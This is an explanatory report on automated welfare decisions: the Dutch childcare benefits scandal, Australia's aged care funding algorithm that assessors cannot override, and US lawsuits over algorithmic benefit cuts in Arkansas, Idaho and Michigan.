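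Parliament had made the choice easier by leaving out a hardship clause for extreme cases. The Council of State, which advises the government on bills, had recommended one in 2004. The cabinet rejected it, in effect because the tax authority had so many payments to process that it should work like a machine. So the government took away officials' power to make exceptions before it had a computer system that could do the job properly.

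### Why appeals failed

The judicial division of the Council of State is the highest court for disputes about benefits. In a 2011 housing benefit case, it ruled that nothing in the law allowed the tax authority to waive or reduce a repayment. It relied on a section that makes the recipient owe the full amount the authority recovers but does not settle how large that amount should be. The court nevertheless applied the same reasoning to childcare benefit and let the tax authority demand everything back.

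Parents challenged this in court on several grounds. One mother argued in 2013 that the repayment had caused her serious financial hardship and that Dutch law requires officials to weigh such consequences. The court ruled that the tax authority had no power to be lenient and so could not weigh them. In 2014 it rejected an argument based on the human right to property, because an advance payment was not yet the parent's property. In 2016 it ruled that the tax authority could not take account even of costs that a parent had demonstrably paid. The court also held that late contributions paid in 2013 could not count towards childcare in 2008 and 2009.

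The rulings also blocked a political solution. In late 2012 Weekers wanted the parents in one case to pay only their missing contributions. In December the court upheld full recovery, his officials told him he had no other legal option, and he gave in. The tax authority, which had itself gone to court to have the strict approach confirmed, could now tell ministers that the law required the approach its own officials had chosen.

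Parents faced other obstacles before they reached a judge. The tax authority took far too long over objections, did not handle them independently of the official who had made the first decision, and explained its decisions badly. The House of Representatives committee found that officials also failed to give courts complete files. Some parents won when the tax authority had unlawfully stopped their payments during the year. In a March 2017 ruling, a mother had to prove only her costs for the months before the payments stopped. But the court presented this as an exception for unlawful stops and kept the all-or-nothing rule for everyone else.

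On 23 October 2019 the court changed its interpretation of a provision that links the benefit to childcare costs. It ruled that parents who had paid part of those costs could receive a partial benefit, and it told the tax authority to avoid disproportionate consequences. Parliament had not changed the repayment rules in the meantime, which suggests the judges could have read the law this way from the start.

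### Who could pay in instalments

A parent who could not repay at once could normally ask for a personal payment plan. The tax authority set a monthly amount she could afford and stopped asking for instalments after two years, although it could deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds for three more years. It refused such a plan if it thought the debt was due to malice or gross negligence. The mother in the example would then have to pay about €417 a month for two years, and if she failed, the tax authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Being labelled malicious or grossly negligent could also exclude her from debt counselling.

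The government estimated that the tax authority had labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people in this way between 2012 and 2019. In a random sample, it found that 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by later standards, because officials had no clear evidence, had not recorded a proper reason or had not told the parent the reason. A common reason for the label was that the parent had been late to report the end of childcare.

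A 2016 memo proposed applying the label automatically, without verification, to everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, so that staff could quickly clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. Amnesty International describes this as the tax authority's practice, but the parliamentary committee it cites found only the proposal and did not know what happened to it. If officials did adopt it, it was probably the most automatic decision in the whole chain, and it needed only a debt threshold.

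### What the inquiries found

*Unprecedented injustice* drew on testimony given under oath by ministers and senior officials. It concluded that ministers, including Prime Minister Mark Rutte, had helped start the hard line on fraud, but it did not find that they had known about all the methods that followed. Several had received warnings. In 2014 Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, supported a proposal to recover only the missing contribution. Officials at Social Affairs opposed it, and neither Wiebes nor Lodewijk Asscher, the minister there, pursued it. Social Affairs was responsible for the policy and Wiebes's ministry carried it out, so each could leave the problem to the other.

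In March 2017 an expert inside the benefits department advised managers to compensate the CAF 11 parents, but nobody passed the advice on to Wiebes. The National Ombudsman recommended the same in August. A month later Wiebes told parliament that there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering, an answer he later described to the committee as "idiotic". The committee concluded that the tax authority, the legislature and the administrative courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law.

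A second committee examined fraud policy across the benefits system and criticised parliament more harshly. The House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024) found that MPs had passed poor laws, failed to repair them and, together with journalists, pushed for a tough line on fraud. It also found that agencies had acted unlawfully and that administrative courts had known about the policy's devastating results and ignored them. In the House's *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, the committee's chair, Michiel van Nispen, gave the example of a letter demanding €125,000 within a short period.

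The second committee recommended moving the Council of State's judicial division into the ordinary judiciary, so that the body that advises on laws would no longer also judge disputes about them. It also called for a right to personal contact with the government, more money for the data protection authority and the abolition of the benefits system. It warned that the same thing could happen again because the causes remained.

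### A discriminatory algorithm or a harsh law

Amnesty International emphasizes the model, arguing that the tax authority engaged in racial profiling and that nobody outside could challenge a system whose workings even its users could not see. The inquiries focus more on laws, ministers and courts. The first inquiry had no mandate to examine risk profiles, so its focus on other causes does not show that the model was unimportant. The second did examine them, and found that risk-based checks had made some groups more likely to come under suspicion and had violated their right to equal treatment.

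The inquiries have the better explanation of the debts. Before 2013, the tax authority had no such model, yet parents were already losing their whole benefit. At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent staff at most about 8,400 different applications from 2013 to 2019, far fewer than the number of people whom officials labelled as malicious or grossly negligent. The monthly number may have changed, but most of these people probably got into trouble some other way. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) compares the Dutch case with one in Norway, where the welfare agency wrongly demanded repayment from at least 2,400 people under national rules that violated European law. There too, parliament and the courts failed to stop the agency for years.

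Amnesty's argument is stronger on who suffered. Because almost any error could cost a family the whole benefit, it mattered a lot whom the tax authority checked. If two mothers had the same gap in their paperwork, officials were more likely to find the foreign mother's. Under a fair repayment rule she would still have faced discrimination and delay, but she might have owed €400 instead of €10,000. Amnesty acknowledges that the model was a small part of the scandal and did not cause all the harm.

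Some descriptions of the model go further than the evidence. Bouwmeester writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality, but the scorecards had no indicator for second nationality. Other indicators may have disadvantaged the same people, and nobody could rule that out without knowing who got high scores. The charge of racial profiling also depends partly on the legal test. Amnesty treats nationality as one element of ethnicity, while the data protection authority asked whether the tax authority had intended to distinguish by race or could have foreseen that it would.

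Secrecy mattered less for the all-or-nothing rule than for the model. Publishing the scorecard would have exposed the citizenship indicator years earlier. But the all-or-nothing rule stayed in force until 2019, even though the court's rulings on repayment were public and ministers had received letters from parents in distress.

### Compensation and the stop letters

In 2020 the cabinet decided to compensate the parents, and it soon set a minimum of €30,000 each. It had expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people received money, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The article summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources believed that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 had not been victims. At the minimum amount, payments to those 20,000 people would total €600 million.

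The dispute concerns letters the tax authority was supposed to send before it stopped a benefit. A parent who received no "stop letter" had no chance to prove that her claim was correct, and the government treated this as evidence of bias against her. Officials warned from the beginning that the tax authority's records showed many of the parents had received a letter. The ministers in charge of compensation knew about the records but did not let staff use them. They assumed the records were incomplete and believed parents who said no letter had come. In 2026 government auditors confirmed that the records existed and saw no reason to doubt their accuracy.

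The government's caution is understandable, because it had ruined families by refusing to believe them when a document was missing. But it could have tested the records against a sample of files before deciding to ignore them. NRC's figure is also uncertain. It rests on seven sources and internal documents, and although the ministry did not explicitly deny it, it did not accept that anyone could calculate the number without reassessing every file. A stop letter shows that a parent had a chance to respond, but it does not prove that the tax authority treated her fairly afterwards. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry will not ask for the money back. But the payments delayed help for people who had certainly been wronged.

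By the summer of 2026 the government had completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Many parents were still waiting for compensation for losses above the standard amount, for which they can apply to the government or to a foundation called SGH. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that SGH was handling about 300 claims a month but needed to handle at least 675 to meet the target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Parents were waiting 180 days for SGH to take up their claims, according to the MP Moinat's questions in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

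*Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes a bill that the cabinet sent to parliament in October to clarify the steps, deadlines and support available to parents. On 25 November a court in The Hague published a ruling that extended the state's liability to harm done to an affected parent's children. A week later the MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

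## Australia's aged care algorithm that assessors may not override

Since November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much home care the Australian government will fund for an older person. A trained assessor still interviews each applicant but cannot change the result, even if she thinks it is plainly wrong. Unlike Robodebt, which cut staff out of most cases, the aged care system takes only the final judgement away from assessors, because the government believes they used it inconsistently.

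### From an interview to a funding level

The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire for people applying to Support at Home, the government's home care programme. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How aged care needs assessments work* describes 13 sections of questions on topics such as health, social support and the home. The tool also includes 11 validated clinical scales for things like mobility, memory and depression. Assessors use the ones relevant to the person's condition. An assessment can take three hours, and assessors do about 24 per cent of them by telephone.

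After entering the answers, the assessor runs the algorithm, which assigns the applicant one of eight levels of ongoing support or classifies them as ineligible. A second person, the assessment delegate, compares the answers with the assessor's notes. A separate algorithm puts the applicant in a priority category, which affects how long they wait for funding.

In 2026 the department released internal papers under freedom of information law, including *Dot points on override* (Blackwood, 2026), an email by the official in charge of the assessment system. The papers explain that the algorithm assesses a person's needs at three levels, starting with what the person can do, then how well their needs are already being met, and finally any "compounding factors" that make their care more complex than that of similar people. Two widows who both struggle to wash and cook may therefore get different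 results if only one of them has a daughter who helps every day, or a further condition that complicates her care.

The programme's regulations, the Aged Care Rules, set out the first two layers but omit the third, which consists of regression equations whose weights come from a statistical analysis of earlier cases. An applicant for home care who had the Rules and her own answers therefore could not work out her level, whereas Robodebt's division was easy to check.

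The department insists that the algorithm is not artificial intelligence, and the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told parliament that pretending otherwise was dishonest. In Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, Laura Davy of the Australian National University argues that the label is irrelevant because opacity, discretion and accountability matter either way.

Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told a Senate inquiry that using them would not be practical, and that they help the assessor write a support plan. The independent senator David Pocock asked how important the notes could be if they had no bearing on the level of care or the priority. If an assessor notes that a man's wife does all his lifting and is about to have surgery, the assessor can consider this when advising on how to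 use his funding, but it will not affect the amount unless one of the set questions also captures it.

### How the override disappeared

The department started work on the tool in 2020. In 2022 it ran a small trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people. Assessors in that trial could override the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's report on the Senate hearing, *What are human assessors good for*. A guide the department issued in May 2025 still allowed assessors to override it, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*.

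The manual that took effect on 1 November 2025 restricted overrides to short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care for people who were not also being recommended ongoing home support. Assessors could no longer use an override to move someone from level 3 to level 4. In talking points for calls to the organisations that employ the assessors, officials wrote that the result for ongoing home support "must be accepted by the assessor". In a draft answer, they also said that assessors could not override this result for First Nations people.

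The software kept its override button because assessors needed it for the permitted cases. The department planned to monitor how they used it and to raise improper use with their employers as part of managing the employers' contracts, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, those contracts are worth $1.5 billion over five years, so an employer had good reason to make its assessors comply.

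Assessors and care providers said they heard about the change only a few days before it took effect. But Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the May 2024 budget. A year later, the department was still publishing guidance that said assessors could override the tool. Asked who had made the decision, Pugh said only that it was "made by government". Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant who served on a working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site.

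According to the talking points, the restriction rested on "clear legal guidance". Less than two weeks before the launch, officials were still emailing each other about example scenarios for the guidance. The department blacked out much of this correspondence before releasing it, partly under the exemption for legal advice, so outsiders cannot check how clear the guidance was. People have reason to be suspicious after Robodebt, but the government's legal position is much stronger this time because the Rules prescribe the criteria for each funding level, whereas Robodebt's averaging had no legal basis.

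### What the trial data could support

In 2023 assessors tried the questionnaire on real applicants across the country and completed 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether these data were good enough to build a classification system on. Its review is among the papers released with Blackwood's email. The consultants did not examine the model itself and wrote that it was outside their scope to say whether the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker". They urged the department to validate the data further and not to rely solely on their opinion.

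Some of the data were sparse. Assessors used the incontinence and depression scales on fewer than 3 per cent of people, or at most about 660, probably because few others met the criteria for those tests. They also rarely used the memory tests until the department reminded them halfway through the trial.

Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding directly. They understood that the department would test the model substantially and use the results to decide how much responsibility to leave with a human. The department collected more than 200,000 further assessments in 2024–25 and used them to change the algorithm. But the government had decided on the override before that financial year began, so those assessments could not have informed its decision.

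They also did not test the version that became binding. Blair Comley, the department's secretary, told senators that there was a "very significant line of sight" between the final algorithm and the earlier validation work, but that it was difficult to say how similar the versions were. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that no outside expert, care provider or advocacy group had audited the final algorithm's results. Pocock wanted independent clinicians to assess some older people and compare their conclusions with the algorithm's. A fair comparison would need two clinicians to assess each person separately, because if they often disagreed with each other, some disagreement with the algorithm would not prove that it was wrong.

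### Who decides, in law and in fact

At the Senate hearing, Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she couldn't change the result. Atkinson said the delegate provided "a point of check and balance" by making sure the assessor had filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represented the person, but that the assessor did not decide the outcome.

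That candid description of the job fits the legal notice that the department published when the system started. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) lists funding levels for ongoing home support among the automated decisions and leaves only "other" classification decisions to the delegate. The notice also covers the priority categories, the allocation of places and the order in which people receive them. Yet a few weeks earlier, in Blackwood's email, the official had said that delegates would decide the levels in practice. The department itself seems to have had trouble describing the role of a decision-maker who has no choice to make.

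The department's *Automating administrative processes* explains that the System Governor, the Aged Care Act's title for the department's secretary, is legally responsible for what the automated programs decide and can override a decision that "isn't correct". This power probably does little for someone when her answers were true and the software processed them as designed, because her funding level is then correct under the Rules, even if a clinician thinks it is inadequate.

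In practice, the level depends on whoever chose the questions, set the criteria and fitted the equations, and on the ministers who made the result binding. Ministers can still intervene. In June 2026, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed care, the government said it would amend the Rules to give them priority. That helps people whose disease is well known and whose advocates can reach a minister. Someone with an unusual combination of problems can only appeal to an assessor, who can't change the result even if they agree with her.

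### When the answers are right and the result is wrong

Officials often answer complaints about poor results by pointing to the assessors. A spokesperson said the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice", and Pugh told the Senate that the tool was only as strong as the information entered into it. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that the output could be entirely wrong even if the assessor's input was right, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

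Pocock described such a case from his electorate. A man with very poor sight could get to the toilet because he knew the layout of his house, so the algorithm classed him as mobile and continent and gave him level 2. But he couldn't see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking. Pocock said any experienced clinician would have given him level 4. The man's daughter moved in and used up her long service leave while he waited for a reassessment. This is a senator's account of one constituent, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. If it is accurate, more careful data entry would not have helped, because the answers about walking and continence were true.

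Since 29 June 2026, delegates have been able to send a finished assessment back for the assessor to correct the answers and rerun the algorithm. The delegate can see both the old and new results. This change will help people whose assessors left something out. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, who thinks the change spares the department from admitting there is a problem.

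The ban on overrides may also tempt assessors to exaggerate. An assessor who believes that a man needs level 4 cannot say so directly, but she can describe his walking as slightly worse than it is and see whether the level rises. Doctors in the veterans' hospitals Lipsky described did something similar when they listed outpatients as awaiting admission. If assessors do this, they will regain some discretion, but in a form that is harder to see than an override with a written reason. The department would also be refining the algorithm with false data.

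### The case for taking the choice away

The government's first argument is that assessors used their discretion unevenly. Pugh told the Senate that under the old programme, people with similar clinical needs often received vastly different packages, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 per cent of the packages assessors approved were at level 4, then the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 per cent. Differences in how frail local populations are could hardly explain so large a gap. Because the money is limited, a generous assessor in one state can lengthen the wait for people in another.

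Pugh also cited the $4 billion in unspent funds that had built up in the old programme as a sign that some people had been allocated more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, since people might also leave money unspent because they can't find a care worker or are saving it for when their health declines.

In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Rae argued that a person always carries out the clinical part of the assessment and that the software only applies the Rules, which "have to be the same for everyone". "An algorithm is just a process," he said. He also said that some people had waited ten months for an assessment under the old system, while the median wait was now consistently under a month. The audit office reported an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, though a few very long waits can raise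 an average without affecting a median much. Assessors spend most of their time on the interview and the questionnaire, so letting them change the result at the end would slow the process only slightly.

Rae's argument about fairness is stronger. If every assessor could change the result, the old differences might return. But the algorithm only ensures that the same answers lead to the same level. Assessors still supply those answers, some after visiting the person's home and others by telephone. Assessors in a region that used to approve many level 4 packages may now record more severe difficulties. The department could check this by comparing answers across regions, as it compared approvals under the old system.

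Rae denied that saving money was a motive and said that aged care spending had risen by more than 40 per cent in four years. Shortly before the launch, the National Aged Care Alliance, a coalition of 43 organisations, argued that much of the new system was designed to control government expenditure. Both may be right, because a government can spend more every year and still want to limit the growth. Controlling spending is a legitimate aim, and an algorithm helps because officials can estimate in advance how many people each threshold will put at each level of care. But setting the thresholds is a political choice about how much care to pay for, and that choice is easy to miss when applicants receive the result as an assessment of their needs.

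### What the review figures show

An applicant who is unhappy with her level has 28 days to ask the department in writing for a review. Early in 2026, Pugh told the Senate that the department had registered about 800 requests since November. It had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13 per cent.

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that there had been 989 requests by early June, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The monthly number had risen from about 14 to about 140. The department had finalised 606 of the requests. It changed 132 decisions and upheld 92, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. The remaining 65 have no stated outcome. Of the decisions it either changed or upheld, the department changed 59 per cent. By July the number of requests had passed 1,000.

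Rae pointed out that only about half of one per cent of assessments go to review, but a frail person may accept a wrong level because she does not know she can challenge it or lacks the energy to try. The 59 per cent doesn't measure the algorithm's error rate either, because people with strong grounds are more likely to ask for a review and persist with it. Reviewers may also have changed some decisions because an answer in the assessment was wrong. According to the department's talking points, the Rules do not allow anyone to approve an ongoing level other than the one the tool produces. If that binds reviewers too, they can correct the facts but must accept the level the algorithm then assigns.

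### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the promised reviews

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began looking into complaints about the tool in April 2026 and reported on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations about automated decisions. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box".

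A year earlier, a department official had written in an email about one of those recommendations that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be true, since the equations were simple enough for an expert to check but had not been published. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the material to reproduce people's results.

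The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The inquiry supports the complaint that people cannot understand or correct the decisions, but it does not show whether the algorithm makes more mistakes than the assessors it replaced. Its main recommendation was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

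The Senate had already passed such a bill on 2 July 2026, sponsored by the Coalition, the Greens and Pocock. It would let qualified assessors overturn the algorithm if they thought it had underestimated a person's needs or priority, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow backdated reassessments for people assessed since November 2025. The governing Labor Party voted against the bill and has the numbers to block it in the House of Representatives. One fair objection is that assessors could only correct results that were too low, so their overrides would nearly always add to the cost, and the differences between regions could return.

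That day Rae promised a way to review decisions in extenuating circumstances. Brown reports in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that humans will be able to overrule the tool. According to Liao, however, assessors can change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines funding. The difference is crucial for someone like Pocock's constituent.

| Route | Who starts it | What it can change |
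|---|---|---|
| Request for review | The applicant, within 28 days | The decision, though the same Rules may bind the reviewer |
| Return for amendment, since June 2026 | The delegate | The answers, after which the algorithm runs again |
| Priority for motor neurone disease, announced June 2026 | The government, for everyone with the disease | The waiting time |
| Review in exceptional circumstances, expected January 2027 | Unclear | Possibly the level itself |
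| Override bill, passed only by the Senate | A qualified assessor | The level or the priority |

In November 2026 a Senate committee also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities. It expects to publish the findings in the first half of 2027, when the algorithm will have been setting people's funding for well over a year.

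## American court cases on automated home care and unemployment decisions

Disabled people in Idaho sued over software that set their care budgets thirteen years before Australia barred assessors from overriding its home care algorithm. People in Arkansas later sued over home care hours, and people in Michigan sued over unemployment benefits. At first, the claimants in all three states knew little more than that they had lost care or money. Suing helped them find out why, because each side in an American civil case can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

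The Idaho and Arkansas cases concern Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. States run it under federal rules and pay for it partly with federal money.

### Arkansas: home care hours by category

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help a disabled person needed each week. They commonly approved up to 56, according to a case summary by the legal research site Midpage (2017). In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services switched to a method called Resource Utilization Groups. A nurse still came to the house and asked 286 questions, but software sorted the person into a group, and everyone in the group got the same number of hours. A single point in the scoring could change the result, according to a Guardian article stored in the AI Incident Database.

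In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Justia), the plaintiffs said their hours of home care had fallen by an average of 43 per cent. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours a week to about 32, or from eight hours a day to about four and a half. Some plaintiffs went without food or stayed in soiled clothing.

People whose home care hours were cut in Arkansas did not know that an algorithm was responsible until Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, began to investigate. During the lawsuit, advocates discovered that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people (The Markup, 2020). Correct answers could therefore lead to a wrong result that the assessor could not change, as in Australia's aged care system.

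But the claimants won on a different point, public notice, which Arkansas agencies must give before they adopt a new rule. In late 2015 the Arkansas Department of Human Services announced that it was combining two care programmes, but it did not say that a new method would replace the nurses' judgement. In November 2017 the state Supreme Court, in *Ledgerwood*, upheld a temporary order protecting the seven people who had sued, because they were likely to win on notice. In May 2018 a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled in their favour and, according to the department, barred it from using the method for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly.

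When a court blocks a rule because of inadequate notice, the agency can bring back the same rule with better notice. The Arkansas Department of Human Services proposed an emergency rule, and a council of legislators approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The trial court held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned that order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote in a dissent, which the newspaper quotes, that the department seemed to have circumvented the ruling "by running to the legislature".

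The second attempt at least took place in public. Disabled people told legislators what had happened to their hours of care, and two health committees recommended against the rules. A subcommittee cleared them anyway, but one of its chairmen, Kim Hammer, said this was "not the system we want", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Arkansas stopped using the method after 2018. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the advocacy group TechTonic Justice writes that the next system classed 30 per cent of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and that many lost their help before they could appeal.

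The department could not go back to letting nurses set the hours, because federal officials had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. One of them wrote during the litigation that the state "may not use nurse discretion" for this purpose, according to an email the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette obtained from the court file. Part of the rule that the claimants challenged in their suit against the state therefore came from the federal government. It is less clear how firmly federal officials insisted on this particular algorithm. Kemp pointed out that the department had not shown that it had even asked about other methods before proposing the emergency rule.

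### Idaho: a care budget built on faulty records

Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor fills in a form about the person's needs, and software turns the answers into a budget. The US District Court for the District of Idaho described the calculation in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). The software starts with a fixed amount and adds or subtracts money for each answer. For one claimant in 2011–12, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. This brought the total to $30,167.94, which the software then adjusted for further answers.

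In 2011 the department cut some budgets by as much as 42 per cent, according to the complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), the civil liberties group that represented the claimants. The department called the reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula, so a claimant could not tell whether her budget had fallen because of a wrong answer or a change in the formula. Federal judges repeatedly rejected the department's notices for failing to explain the cuts, and an injunction restored more than $16 million in assistance.

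Once the claimants' lawyers could examine the formula, they found that it was based on poor data. The department had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them. This was a loss of 79 per cent of the original records. The court's figure of 66 per cent fits only the records left after the first 1,300 or so were removed.

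The department replied that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. That might have been a good answer if the other records had been lost at random, but the department's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented. He attributed this to a change in record-keeping there. The judge, Lynn Winmill, also reasoned that so many known errors were evidence of unknown ones.

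Department officials estimated that the formula would give 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little, or roughly 360 to 540 people in a programme of about 3,600. They answered that the average participant spent less than his budget, but that did not help the people whose budgets were too small. The department knew that it had to recalculate the formula every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many budgets were inadequate. A manager testified that the department had meant to test the formula but had received legal advice to stop during the lawsuit.

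Idaho had once let people ask for a human to reconsider their budgets, and 62 per cent of the reconsidered budgets went up. This suggests that reconsideration caught many errors, although, as with the Australian reviews, the figure is not the formula's error rate. Idaho had since abolished the process. Instead, a programme manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. The manager did not have to give a reason for refusing. Hearing officers could send a case back but could not change the amount.

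Many participants could not have managed an appeal alone, and 859 of them had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. A lawyer asked the same manager how the department made sure that someone filed an appeal for such a person if no one volunteered. She answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

### What due process required in Idaho

The US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law, and courts treat a benefit that a person already receives as property. To decide how much process is due, a judge weighs what the person could lose, how likely the current procedure is to produce a mistake and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and what those safeguards would cost the government. Judge Winmill applied this test in March 2016 and ruled that both the appeal process and the formula violated due process.

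The judge ordered the department to write a standard for "health and safety", find a competent helper for everyone before confirming a cut, improve the formula and test it regularly. He also gave preliminary approval to a settlement that opened the formulas to participants and the public. He didn't choose a new formula, because the experts disagreed about how to fix the old one. He also refused to rule that Idaho must ignore its budget, so the state could still decide how much to spend in total.

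The remedy has taken far longer than the ruling did. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho has yet to introduce a fair replacement, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outsider who works with both sides, to speed things up.

### Michigan: when silence counted as fraud

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When the software found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's report, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. The program could not establish whether a claimant meant to deceive, but if she did not reply in time, it recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. It did the same if she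 ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if she also stated that she had not given false information on purpose.

The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. It charged one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, $7,095 for overpaid benefits plus a $28,380 penalty. People had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

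Many missed the deadline because they never saw the notice. The agency sent its messages to Teddy Broe's online account, which he had stopped checking when his benefits ended. Some people were partly to blame. Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency, and someone checked her account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud finding. But people ignore letters for many reasons, and hardly any of those reasons are evidence of fraud.

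Replying did not necessarily help either. Grant Bauserman, a plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. Three months later it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money.

The AI Incident Database's *Fast Enterprises* gives an error rate of 85 per cent and says that the system falsely accused more than 34,000 people between 2013 and 2015, which implies about 40,000 accusations in total. The rate seems to cover only fraud findings that the software made without human oversight, not the agency's decisions on ordinary unemployment claims. The people falsely accused had not necessarily received the right amount, since someone who misreported her wages by mistake owed money but had not committed fraud.

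Staff could also make the findings themselves, but the same decision rules required them to treat a claimant's silence as fraud. So a staff member's name on a file didn't show that anyone had considered the claimant's intentions.

### Who had to answer in Michigan

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. To settle an early federal lawsuit against its staff, the state agreed to stop collecting these debts and review the findings. The legislature later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. These changes altered the rule and helped people it had harmed, whereas Bauserman's successful protest had corrected only his own file.

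His lawsuit then established that people could claim compensation as well as refunds. In July 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled four to three that people can sue Michigan for money when it violates their rights under the state constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. David Viviano, a dissenting judge, objected that only the legislature could create such a right. The court had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether MiDAS had violated the constitution. Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022) reported that the case could cover as many as 40,000 people. The state settled the case for $20 million later that year.

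In federal court, Cahoo and several others sued individual officials and the companies that had worked on MiDAS. The judge refused to let them represent everyone affected. In the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), two agency supervisors won because the remaining claimants could not show that the procedures in their cases had violated any clearly established law. This test helps officials who introduce a new kind of system, since courts may not have ruled on anything like it before.

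| Case | Legal ground | What the claimants gained | What remained open to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledgerwood, Arkansas | No proper notice of a new rule | Protection from cuts and, later, a statewide ban until the state adopted the rule properly | Adopting the same algorithm again |
| K.W., Idaho | Due process | An order to repair and test the formula, and access to it | Designing the new formula and setting total spending |
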